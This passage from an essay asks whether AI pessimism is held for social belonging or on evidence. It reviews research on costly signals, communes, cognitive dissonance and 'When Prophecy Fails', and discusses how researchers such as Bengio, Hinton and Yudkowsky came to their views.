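Henrich uses this to answer what he calls the Mickey Mouse problem. Millions of people can describe Mickey Mouse, who is as strange as many gods, but nobody worships him. Henrich argues that this is because nobody makes sacrifices for him. He also cites research in which young children believed in germs, which they could not see, but not in mermaids. Adults tell stories about mermaids but don't act as if mermaids exist, whereas a parent who believes in germs makes everyone wash their hands. This evidence fits his theory but isn't a strong test of it, since adults also tell children that germs are real and mermaids are not.

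Henrich's theory and the signalling theories can explain the same sacrifice differently. In Iannaccone's signalling theory, members of a church learn from each other's distinctive clothes who will contribute, and they need not differ in what they think about God. In Henrich's theory, villagers who see a stranger drink from a well learn what he thinks about the water. When Hinton left Google to warn about AI, his departure could have both assured other campaigners that he was on their side and convinced the public that he meant it. It was partly reasonable for the public to believe him more, because he knows far more about AI than most people do and his sincere opinion is worth having. But people who became pessimists because of his departure learned nothing new from it about AI itself. If some of them then resigned from their own jobs, their sacrifices would persuade others in turn, without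 anyone having new evidence about AI.

### Nineteenth-century communes

In the nineteenth century, many thousands of Americans gave up ordinary life to live and work in communes, some for religious reasons and others for socialism or another secular ideal. These communes are a harder test than laboratory games because members had to share the labour for years, and each had a reason to leave the work to others.

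Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed on their members. If sacrifice screens out idlers, communes that demanded more should have lasted longer. This was true of religious communes, but among secular ones, demanding more was not associated with longer survival.

This makes it harder to explain AI pessimism by the benefits of sacrifice, because AI pessimism is a secular belief and the secular communes in the study seem to have gained nothing from demanding sacrifices of their members. One possible reason is that people judge a secular rule by its usefulness. A socialist who has to give up coffee will ask what this does for socialism, and may leave if nobody has a good answer. A believer who thinks that God forbids coffee has an answer that no one can check. *Where Have All the Communes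 Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2019) discusses a related argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, that religions can promise rewards in an afterlife. If a commune promises prosperity by next autumn, its members will see whether it comes.

AI pessimism lies somewhere between the two. It offers no afterlife, and people can check many of its claims about what AI systems will be able to do. But anyone who thinks that human survival is at stake can say what a sacrifice is for, which the socialist who went without coffee could not. This reason justifies some sacrifices better than others. Quitting a company that one believes is endangering everyone plainly follows from the belief, but a campaign that told its members to shave their heads would need to explain how that served its cause.

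The study is also limited as evidence about cause, because the communes chose their own rules. A commune whose members already trusted each other may have been able to demand more without losing them, in which case strictness would be a result of cohesion. Lang's results also suggest this, since signals that people had not chosen had no effect. The religious advantage may not be general either. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and found that size, age and land ownership affected survival, but religion had no significant direct effect once they controlled for other factors. They did not test whether strict communes outlasted lax ones.

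A group's survival also doesn't settle why people join it. A secular commune that collapsed after three years may still have given its members close friends and a sense of purpose. People could adopt AI pessimism for such rewards even if their sacrifices did nothing to strengthen the movement. The commune study is evidence against the claim that secular groups benefit from costly beliefs, but much weaker evidence against the claim that people will make sacrifices for good company.

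### Objections

Beliefs can act as signals even though they are invisible. Williams and Funkhouser rightly point out that people are good at working out what others believe from what they say and do. Funkhouser accepts that this limits the theory to beliefs people discuss and display. An opinion about the quickest way to work is unlikely to be a signal, and so is the dread of someone who reads about AI alone and never mentions it. The belonging account explains little about that person's dread unless they hope to join the group later.

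A more serious difficulty is that professing a belief is easier than holding it. If Nadia wants to please her neighbours, she can sign the petition and privately disagree with it. Many people do something similar. In one American poll, 62% of Democrats said they would rather see a giant meteor destroy all human life than see Donald Trump re-elected in 2020. Williams thinks that almost none of them meant it, and that they were using the question to show which side they were on.

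His reply is that pretending has drawbacks too. Liars have to remember what they told whom, and most people dislike feeling like frauds. Their friends may also be watching. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, discusses a follower of the QAnon conspiracy theory who told an interviewer in 2021 that Trump was still running the government. Westra expects that if this man had admitted Trump was not, his fellow believers would have called him disloyal and perhaps shunned him, whereas nobody shuns a person for changing their mind about where they left a marble. People who really believe can pass such scrutiny more easily. In a mathematical model by Golman, of Carnegie Mellon University, people assume that anyone who voices an unpopular opinion has bad values. The resulting pressure on what people say can then change what they privately believe, through motivated reasoning and through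 hearing so many arguments for one side.

So a person who begins by professing a belief has reasons to end up holding it. None of this research shows how often that happens, and philosophers disagree about whether the result deserves to be called a belief. In *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser insists that signalling beliefs are "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". Westra describes others who think the QAnon follower's attitude is closer to make-believe. If they are right, it is hard to see how such an attitude could give Ivanov panic attacks or cost Coxon his equity.

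The theory's greatest weakness is that it can explain any unpopular belief after the fact, so it gives no reason to suspect one in particular. Nearly every group has some belief that outsiders find odd, and nearly every such belief brings its holders some friends. The early supporters of continental drift faced a good deal of scorn from other geologists and presumably enjoyed each other's company, yet they were right that the continents move.

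Williams tries to address this by listing four marks of a signalling belief. It should be specific to a group, be widely advertised, be most common among those with the most to gain from proving their loyalty, and have strangely little connection with the rest of what believers think and do. He says no single mark is enough. His example of the last one is Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were running a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. Tens of thousands of people said they believed it, but almost all of them did no more than leave the restaurant a one-star review, and only one went there to investigate.

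Williams expects outsiders to have little reason to form a signalling belief, because the evidence for it is poor. This first mark is hard to apply to AI because pessimists and their critics disagree about whether the evidence for catastrophe is poor. The second mark fits any belief that people think is urgent, since someone who has really seen a fire will also shout about it.

The fourth mark is more informative, but it conflicts with the rest of the theory. By this mark, someone who talks about extinction but changes nothing in their life looks like a signaller, yet by the argument about burnt bridges, so does someone who gives up a career, and a very committed one. Funkhouser, unlike Williams, expects signalling beliefs to guide what people do, including how they vote. A critic who uses both the fourth mark and the burnt-bridges argument can find evidence of signalling in whatever a pessimist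 does.

What people do, and in front of whom, can show whether they hold a belief sincerely or for their group's approval. If a man moves his furniture upstairs at night, when his neighbours won't see, his behaviour makes sense only if he expects a flood. If he paints a wave on his front door, he may expect one too, but the wave would please his flood-fearing neighbours even if he didn't. Most of the sacrifices that AI pessimists cite were public, and many were also sensible if the danger is real, so they fit both explanations. Their quieter decisions, about pensions or where to live, would separate the two better, but hardly anyone has collected evidence about those.

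## Do sacrifices make people believe more firmly?

People who have given up a career for a belief are usually very sure of it, and critics could use this against AI pessimists. If making a sacrifice strengthens the belief behind it, the pessimists who have given up the most will be surer than their evidence warrants. But sacrifice and confidence could also be correlated because people who are already sure are more willing to make sacrifices, or because people who begin to doubt leave the group.

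### Three explanations

Suppose that 100 villagers think a nearby volcano may erupt this year. Half of them are 90% sure and the other half are 50% sure. Forty of the surer villagers and ten of the less sure sell their houses cheaply and move to a camp across the bay. The average confidence is then 82% in the camp and 58% in the village. After a cold winter, the ten less sure campers return to the village. The average is now 90% in the camp and 57% in the village.

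Nobody changed their mind about the volcano, but a visitor who arrived in spring might conclude that moving to the camp had made people more confident. To find out whether moving had any effect, the visitor would have to know what each person thought beforehand and track down the people who went home. Ideally, someone would have drawn lots to decide who moved.

The three explanations have different implications for AI pessimists. If only people who are already very sure give up their equity, we can infer from Coxon's resignation that he was very sure before he resigned. If sacrifice strengthens belief, some of his confidence today may come from having resigned. And if doubters tend to leave, the members of a campaign may agree with one another partly because those who disagreed have left.

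### An embarrassing test

In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills pointed out that a club with a harsh initiation will attract only people who badly want to join, so its members may like it more even if the initiation has no effect on them. They therefore assigned people to initiations at random.

Their volunteers were 63 college women who had agreed to join a discussion group about the psychology of sex. The experimenter told some of them that they first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading aloud to him, and everyone who took the test passed. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was a live discussion by her new group. All of them actually heard the same recording, which Aronson and Mills had made as boring as they could. On it, three students mumbled and contradicted themselves about the sexual behaviour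 of lower animals.

The women then answered 17 questions about the discussion and the speakers, most of them on a scale from 0 to 15.

| Initiation (21 women each) | What they read aloud | Total rating | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages from novels | 195.3 | 11.5 |
| Mild | Five words such as "virgin" and "petting" | 171.1 | 10.1 |
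| None | Nothing | 166.7 | 9.8 |

Aronson and Mills explained the result with cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger had published two years earlier. According to Festinger, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and try to relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. A woman who had just read obscenities to a stranger could more easily tell herself that the discussion was worth it than that the reading had been pleasant. Psychologists call this effort justification, which means valuing something more because one has suffered or worked for it.

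Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women in the severe group were keener to begin with, and only one woman refused the test, so the less keen ones did not drop out. The experiment is therefore real evidence that an unpleasant experience can change an attitude, but the groups were so small that the true difference between the severe and mild initiations could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 45 points.

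The women in the severe group may also have liked the group more because they were pleased with themselves for passing a hard test, or because they hoped for racier discussions later. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) describes an attempt to rule out several such explanations. The experimenters used electric shocks in place of obscene words, and again found that people liked a dull group more after a harsher initiation.

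Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the task. The effect of the initiation's severity depended on whether people had received the reward. Dissonance theory predicts this, because someone rewarded for an unpleasant experience already has a reason for having gone through with it.

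Effort justification is in tension with the belonging account, which says that people hold on to a costly belief because their group rewards them for it. A sacrifice that a group rewards generously needs little justifying. Ravi, who lost his old friends over the founder's chats with the dead but came out $20 a week ahead, doesn't need to persuade himself that it was worthwhile. Effort justification should have a stronger effect on someone who lost their friends and got nothing in return. A critic can apply one theory to some pessimists and the other to the rest, but the more strongly one applies to a particular sacrifice, the more weakly the other does.

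Liking a group is also different from believing what it says, since someone can be fond of a church choir and have doubts about God. Aronson and Mills asked whether the discussion was interesting, not whether the speakers were right about animals. Applying their result to AI pessimism requires assuming that people who come to like a group more also become surer of what it says, which is plausible but not always true.

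### Ten weeks in a fraternity

Many American fraternities haze their new members, putting them through exhausting exercise, menial work, heavy drinking or beatings. Members often say this brings people together, and many social scientists have agreed. Outsiders can rarely check, because hazing is against the rules and fraternities keep it secret.

The anthropologist Aldo Cimino and the psychologist Benjamin Thomas persuaded one fraternity to let them study its new members, and reported the results in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022). They followed six groups of new members between 2012 and 2014, each for about ten weeks. The new members filled in an anonymous survey five times, about how harsh and how fun their induction was and how close they felt to one another and to the fraternity. Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing* explains that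 the researchers measured solidarity in seven ways so that critics couldn't object that they had chosen the wrong measure.

The new members grew closer over the ten weeks, but hazing seems to have contributed little. Cimino told The Daily Texan that harsher inductions were associated with slightly more solidarity, but that the effect of having fun "dwarfed" this (*Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, 2022).

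This finding bears on the effort-justification part of dissonance theory, and it suggests that the effect is weak in at least one real group. But Cimino and Thomas could not randomly assign the harsher treatment, and they studied only one fraternity. A defender of the theory could also point out that Aronson and Mills deliberately made their group boring, and that people who enjoy a fraternity's parties have less to justify. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the theory to people who find their group disappointing. The theory would then apply better to Meindertsma, who prefers writing databases to campaigning about AI, than to Ivanov, who thinks working on AI safety is a lot of fun.

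Cimino suggests that hazing might instead drive out weakly committed people, as strange clothes do in a strict church. The members who remain would then be more devoted than the average newcomer, even though the hazing had not made any of them more devoted. But Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, write that there is very little rigorous evidence for any of the main theories of hazing, including this one.

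### Arguing for higher fees

Other research on dissonance concerns how people's opinions change after they argue for something they disagree with. In the standard experiment, called induced compliance, a researcher asks students to write in favour of a policy they dislike, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher simply instructs some students to write, but reminds the others that they are free to refuse. According to dissonance theory, students who felt they had a choice should be more uncomfortable, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote as the others can, and they should relieve this discomfort by becoming more favourable to higher fees.

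For decades, this was one of the theory's main sources of evidence. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, the effect was an enormous 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger experiment based on that one. Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. The students had five minutes to list arguments, usually for raising their own university's fees. Those who were reminded that they could refuse rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who were not, so the reminder worked as intended.

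Free choice made no difference to the students' opinions. On another nine-point scale, where 9 meant strong agreement that fees should rise, students who had felt free to refuse averaged 2.60 and the others 2.66. The experiment was large enough to make even a small effect unlikely. Its results are hard to reconcile with free choice raising agreement by more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

A third group of students, who wrote about which other university policies deserved attention, were less favourable to higher fees than the students who had argued for them. So arguing for a view did seem to move people towards it, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. Dissonance may still explain this, because Vaidis and colleagues think that students who simply follow an instruction can also feel some conflict. A simpler explanation is that the students became aware of some reasons for higher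 fees by spending five minutes thinking of them.

The result counts against dissonance theory's claim that people change their opinions more when they have freely chosen to act against them. It is weak evidence about effort justification, since typing for five minutes takes little effort. It is more relevant to Ng's remark that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said about AI. But the comparison is poor, because most of these students did not agree with what they typed, and the people Ng describes presumably believed their own first statements.

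Pessimists might still talk themselves into greater confidence by the simpler route. Someone who spends five years writing about how AI could kill people will know many ways it could happen, and may have thought very little about why it might not. But this would affect anyone who argues for one side, including people paid to explain that AI is safe, and it would not require any sacrifice.

### Waiting for the flying saucers

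The best-known story about people who clung to a costly belief comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, promoted the prophecy so persistently that he lost his job. Festinger and his colleagues joined the group by pretending to be believers, and paid several observers to do the same.

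On 20 December, the followers gathered at Martin's house. They had removed the metal from their clothes and practised a password for boarding the flying saucer, "I left my hat at home". No saucer came. Early the next morning, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers had been turning most reporters away, but now they telephoned the newspapers themselves. They also said that they would sing carols outside on Christmas Eve, in case the aliens came then.

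Festinger, Riecken and Schachter had predicted something like this. They thought that people who had invested heavily in a belief, and had fellow believers to support them, would keep it after events proved it wrong. They would then try to win converts, because a belief is easier to hold when others share it. The book reports that the group made little effort to recruit anyone before the flood failed to arrive, tried hard to do so afterwards, and never lost its faith.

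The University of Michigan unsealed a box of Festinger's papers in early 2025. Kelly, an independent scholar, used them in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) to check the book's account, and concludes that its central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had been looking for converts for months. As early as April, the aliens had told Martin to spread the news. Laughead's warnings had appeared in a magazine, and Martin had annoyed the local police by preaching to high-school students. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted that newspaper publicity had led to a lot of recruiting. In one case, Laughead told five visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, and added, "that's pretty select, isn't it?"

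Kelly also compares how the book treats two visitors. In early December, a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, after the saucers had not come when expected, she spent more than an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The book places the first visit in a period of little recruiting, but presents the second as an example of how hard the group was now trying to recruit.

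The psychologists also helped cause the events they described. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had great spiritual authority, a belief he encouraged. One of the paid observers claimed to have dreamed that a shining man had rescued her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of people like her as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

Riecken's influence mattered most on the night the saucers failed to come. He pressed the others to admit that they hadn't come, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said that he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had "given up just about everything" and could not afford to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the message about God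 calling off the flood.

Laughead's reply is the best evidence in the episode that sacrifice can strengthen a belief, because he gave his losses as his reason for believing. But he was trying to comfort a man he admired, who was only pretending to be in distress. Whatever effect his sacrifices had, he did not hold to the original prophecy for long. In 1955 he told a UFO magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin told the same magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group soon broke up. Martin taught new followers for many years under the name Sister Thedra, and they later compiled her teachings into 24 volumes, none of which defends the prophecy.

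Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is the weaker part of his case. She waited in a back garden for a spaceship and later said she had never expected a physical one. She may have been reinterpreting her belief to avoid admitting a mistake, as dissonance theory predicts. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. All three went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, and later studied them together in Latin America. They seem to have stopped believing in the flood but kept nearly all their other beliefs.

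Responses to Kelly's recent article have been mixed so far. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes a report in The Debrief which accepts that Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches, but adds that not everyone thinks he has completely overturned the older work. The book would be easiest to defend on the question of what Martin privately believed. The claim that the group began recruiting only after the prophecy failed would be much harder to defend, because the psychologists' own notes contradict it.

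*When Prophecy Fails* is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit harder, or that this group's faith lasted. Nor does it show how believers behave when left to themselves. A smaller story in the book, about a believer who would not break the seal on a box of Martin's prophecies to get his own papers back, also appears to be invented. According to Kelly, one of the paid observers had the box. Some people who had given up a great deal did keep believing for several days after the flood failed to come, with encouragement from undercover psychologists.

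Other groups have set dates for the end of the world that passed, and they mostly did not behave as Festinger predicted. Kelly summarises several studies. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted a catastrophe lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions. In 1962, Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose members had spent weeks in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members did not look for converts when they came out, though by Hardyck and Braden's account they had kept their faith.

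Two influential reviews, by Melton in 1985 and Dawson in 1999, concluded that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly objects that scholars are much more likely to notice a group that still exists than one that fell apart soon after its prophecy failed. He also says that, of five groups Melton counted as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. As with the volcano camp, scholars who study only the people who stayed will conclude that disappointment strengthens belief.

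### Devotion and confidence

Some psychologists study people who would fight or die for a group. They define identity fusion as a feeling of being one with the group, so that a threat to it feels like a threat to oneself. One theory is that people fuse with those who have suffered alongside them.

*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports several tests of this theory. Among 380 American Vietnam veterans, those who had been through more painful combat experiences, such as losing a close comrade, were more fused with their fellow veterans (a correlation of 0.20) and more willing to help veterans in need (0.18). In a survey of 146 past and present fraternity and sorority members, those who felt that their initiation had helped to define who they were reported more fusion and more willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group (a correlation of 0.43 for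 both).

The fraternity result is stronger but harder to interpret, because loving a fraternity may lead people to remember its initiation as more meaningful. It also does not contradict Cimino and Thomas's finding, since the researchers asked how much the initiation had defined people, not how harsh it was. The result for veterans is weaker, but soldiers do not choose whether a friend dies beside them, so it is less likely that the most devoted ones sought out the worst experiences. If shared suffering does bind people, AI pessimists who have faced ridicule together may have become more loyal to one another.

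However, people can be loyal to a group without being confident in a forecast. A soldier may be ready to die for his platoon and also think that his side is losing the war. None of these correlations concerns how likely anyone thought something was. A pessimist who became more devoted to other campaigners might find it more painful to disagree with them, which could eventually affect the pessimist's beliefs, but these studies did not test whether it does.

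Research on sacred values has the same limitation. A value is sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits. In surveys published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Some people thought their side should never give up certain things, such as its claim to the land, whatever it got in return. When the researchers added a large sum of money to a deal that required such a concession, these people became angrier and more supportive of violence. They reacted better if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

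These people were rejecting a trade, and how firmly they refused did not depend on how sure they were of any fact. The same can be true of someone who turns down a job at an AI company. Suppose Lena, an engineer, thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. She might refuse to help build it for $300,000 a year, and be insulted by an offer of $3 million, because she thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives. Her colleague Owen might put the chance at 60% and take the job, because he has a mortgage and expects someone else to build it anyway. Someone who judged their confidence by the money they turned down would wrongly conclude that Lena thought catastrophe more likely than Owen did.

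### What the evidence still supports

The initiation experiments still give some support to the idea that people like a group more after suffering to join it. The effect may be small outside the laboratory, and no experiment as large as the one by Vaidis and colleagues has tested it. The idea that sacrifice makes people surer of a claim about the world has much less support. The best-known evidence for it was *When Prophecy Fails*, but even if the book had been accurate, the study had no comparison group of followers who believed the prophecy just as firmly but had given up nothing.

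The other two explanations of the link between sacrifice and confidence rest on weaker assumptions. We would expect people who are nearly certain of a disaster to sacrifice more to prevent it than people who doubt it, and people who lose their faith to be more likely to leave. In Lang's experiments, costly signals went with greater cooperation only when people had chosen to send them, which also fits the view that commitment comes first. So when a pessimist has given up a great deal, the most likely explanation is that they were already very sure.

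The sacrifice may still have affected what they think now. Like Maya, who had persuaded her brother not to have children, anyone who has sacrificed a lot for a belief would find it painful to learn that the belief had been unreasonable, and Laughead more or less admitted this. Researchers could measure the effect better in AI pessimists than in most people, because many pessimists publish their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They could compare the estimates people gave before resigning from a company with those they gave years later, and do the same for people who had the same worries but stayed in their jobs. They would also have to include people who resigned and then lost interest in the subject, who are the hardest to find.

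Kokotajlo's forecasts are weak evidence of what such a study might find. He was prepared to lose a fortune when he left OpenAI, yet he later pushed back his forecast for powerful AI by about a year. Evidently he could still change some opinions connected with his sacrifice. But Martin gave up her date too, and she continued to say she was receiving messages from space. People can revise a date without questioning the belief behind it, so changes in how likely they think catastrophe is would be more informative than changes in when they expect it.

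## Does the belonging account fit how people became AI pessimists?

People who make large sacrifices for AI pessimism were probably very sure of it beforehand. The belonging account and the costly-belief reply differ on how they became sure, and several well-known pessimists have described how it happened to them.

### What each account predicts

Nadia the accountant moved to the fishing town before she came to blame the wind farm. If the belonging account is right, most AI pessimists should likewise have met other pessimists, or wanted to join them, before becoming pessimists themselves. We should also expect pessimists who voice doubts to lose friends, invitations or jobs. Those who leave the group should gradually lose the belief, as Nadia probably would if she moved to a city where nobody talked about turbines.

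If the costly-belief reply is right, people should become AI pessimists while they still have strong motives to reject pessimism, such as a career in building AI, and before they know anyone who would reward them for it. The group would have no particular need to punish doubters. People who left the group would mostly remain pessimists, because the evidence would look the same from outside.

These predictions are less decisive than they seem. A geology student usually learns the evidence for ice ages after joining a geology department, but that doesn't suggest she believes in them to please her classmates. Arguments for AI pessimism also circulate mostly among pessimists, so people who reason honestly will often meet the group before they adopt the belief. Someone who left the group and no longer believes may have left because they stopped believing. The most informative cases are people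 who became pessimists while they had a good position among those who rejected the belief and little contact with those who held it.

### Bengio looks away, then looks

Yoshua Bengio was close to that position. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it gave little thought to whether his work could do harm. He describes how this changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He also thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, which gave him a respectable reason not to worry.

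When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its successes impressed him more. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably without a fundamental design change. Bengio had argued in his papers that such systems lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. If existing systems were already this good and his method could close the remaining gap, human-level AI might be near. He became 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

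This history fits the costly-belief reply well. Bengio had built his identity on doing something useful for humanity, and many of his colleagues shared the arguments he had used to set the danger aside. He writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people naturally brush the thought away or find comfort in reassuring arguments. By his account, this kind of motive inclined him towards optimism for years, until AI systems did things he had not expected.

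Bengio's account is imperfect evidence because he wrote it after changing his mind, and people often misremember why they did so. He was also in contact with pessimists. He thanks several colleagues for helping with the essay, including the AI safety researchers David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, but doesn't say whether they had influenced his views. And he says that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. But the belonging account fits him only if he valued some group's approval more than what he was risking, and as a Turing Award winner he already had about as much standing as a computer scientist can get.

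Bengio gained his standing among people worried about AI after he changed his mind in early 2023. In September 2026, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). That standing could make it harder for him to change his mind again, but it is a poor explanation of why he did so in 2023.

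### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind in the same few months, although he had been gloomy about AI for years. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a conference. Hinton said he did not expect AI before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

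In 2015 Hinton's dark view of AI's future required little sacrifice from him, since he went on working as before. In 2023 he changed his view of how capable the machines were. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He now thought that models like GPT-4 knew a thousand times as much as a person while having far fewer connections. Copies of a model could also share what they learned, so if one learned some quantum mechanics, every copy could know it at once, whereas a physicist has to spend years teaching it to students.

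Changing his mind harmed Hinton's career less than it might have harmed Bengio's. Hinton was 75 and left Google partly because of his age. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes him cheerfully telling students in Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly and would "die before the end". Bengio, by contrast, wrote about his fears for a 20-month-old grandchild. But Hinton also said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months, and he told The New York Times that he regretted his life's work.

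He also received a lot of attention. After he resigned, Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House all contacted him, according to The Decoder (2023). *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he briefed US senators in September 2026, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists the next month in calling for a global body to contain AI. A famous scientist who resigns to give a warning must expect some attention, so it may have been one of his reasons for speaking publicly. It explains less well why he changed his opinion about computers and brains. He had also worked on neural networks for decades when most of his field thought they would fail, so being in a minority probably troubled him less than it would most people.

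Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are not independent evidence, because either man may have influenced the other. They know each other well, and Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. But both also point to the abilities of the latest language models, which would have given them the same reason to change their minds at the same time.

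Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but Forlini reports that in 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. He is starting an AI company, AMI Labs, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but Bengio and Hinton also had strong reasons to be optimistic before 2023. All three came from the same small circle of researchers and saw the same new models, so belonging to that circle cannot explain why only two of them became pessimists, and the models cannot fully explain it either.

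### Yudkowsky's first plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he says he grew up distrusting warnings about technology. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry if it had existed a hundred years earlier. When he was nine, he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that attacked predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to think that anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate it out of existence.

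Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines from individual molecules. Fellow enthusiasts were saying that people could easily defend themselves against its misuse. He thought this was foolish, and while arguing with them he first noticed that humanity might not survive. He even suspected that he had missed the danger because he was too attached to the technology's benefits. He then decided that people should build AI at full speed, to have it before nanotechnology. He had already planned to do this and had only found a new reason for it.

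By 2001 Yudkowsky had recognised that an AI might not be friendly, but he kept to his plan to build one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he abandoned the plan in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done. He thinks he delayed mainly because he did not yet feel, at a gut level, that a mistake could kill him and everyone else. But he also didn't want to admit that he was not ready to start coding. Among people trying to build human-level AI, anyone who admitted this would see their status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". He was afraid of how others would react, but he had also come to share their attitude.

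By his own account, Yudkowsky was biased against pessimism partly because he wanted a group's approval. He had no large community of pessimists to join in 2002, and LessWrong did not open until 2009. The costly-belief reply predicts this order of events.

He kept his sense of importance after the change. He had expected to help build a machine that would transform the future, and now he was one of very few people trying to stop such a machine from killing everyone. He was aware of the temptation to feel important, and avoided telling himself "I almost destroyed the world!" because he thought it too prideful. He also wrote his account six years later, for readers he was teaching to think more clearly, and a dramatic story of error and recovery suits that purpose. One reader asked how much these past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, which is a fair question because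 someone who was once very confident and very wrong could be so again.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who has also studied cognitive biases, says that most pessimists like technology and are enthusiastic about AI. They tend to think that a safe superintelligence would soon save them and their families from disease and unwanted death, yet they argue against building one. Herd says he feels "a huge temptation" to overrate arguments that AI is safe, so that he could finally say "let's build it!" He grants that pessimists also have motives for pessimism, including loyalty to their group and a wish to be proved right.

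If Herd is right, many pessimists had to give up an attractive hope. But he is reporting an impression rather than a count. A love of technology could also make pessimism more appealing than indifference. AI is the most important invention in history on both the hopeful view and the frightening one, and an enthusiast might find either easier to accept than the idea that AI will be useful but ordinary.

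### Pressure to agree

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, felt the kind of social pressure the belonging account describes. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%. This is still AI pessimism, but he had met people who were far more certain. One put the chance at 96%, despite doing badly on a test of whether their confidence matched how often they were right.

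Some of the pressure Sempere felt concerned how to estimate the risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had divided it into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Six steps at 80% each, for example, would give about 26%. Nate Soares argued that this method is biased. Sempere wanted to give that argument some weight without treating it as settled, but felt that people around him expected him just to accept it.

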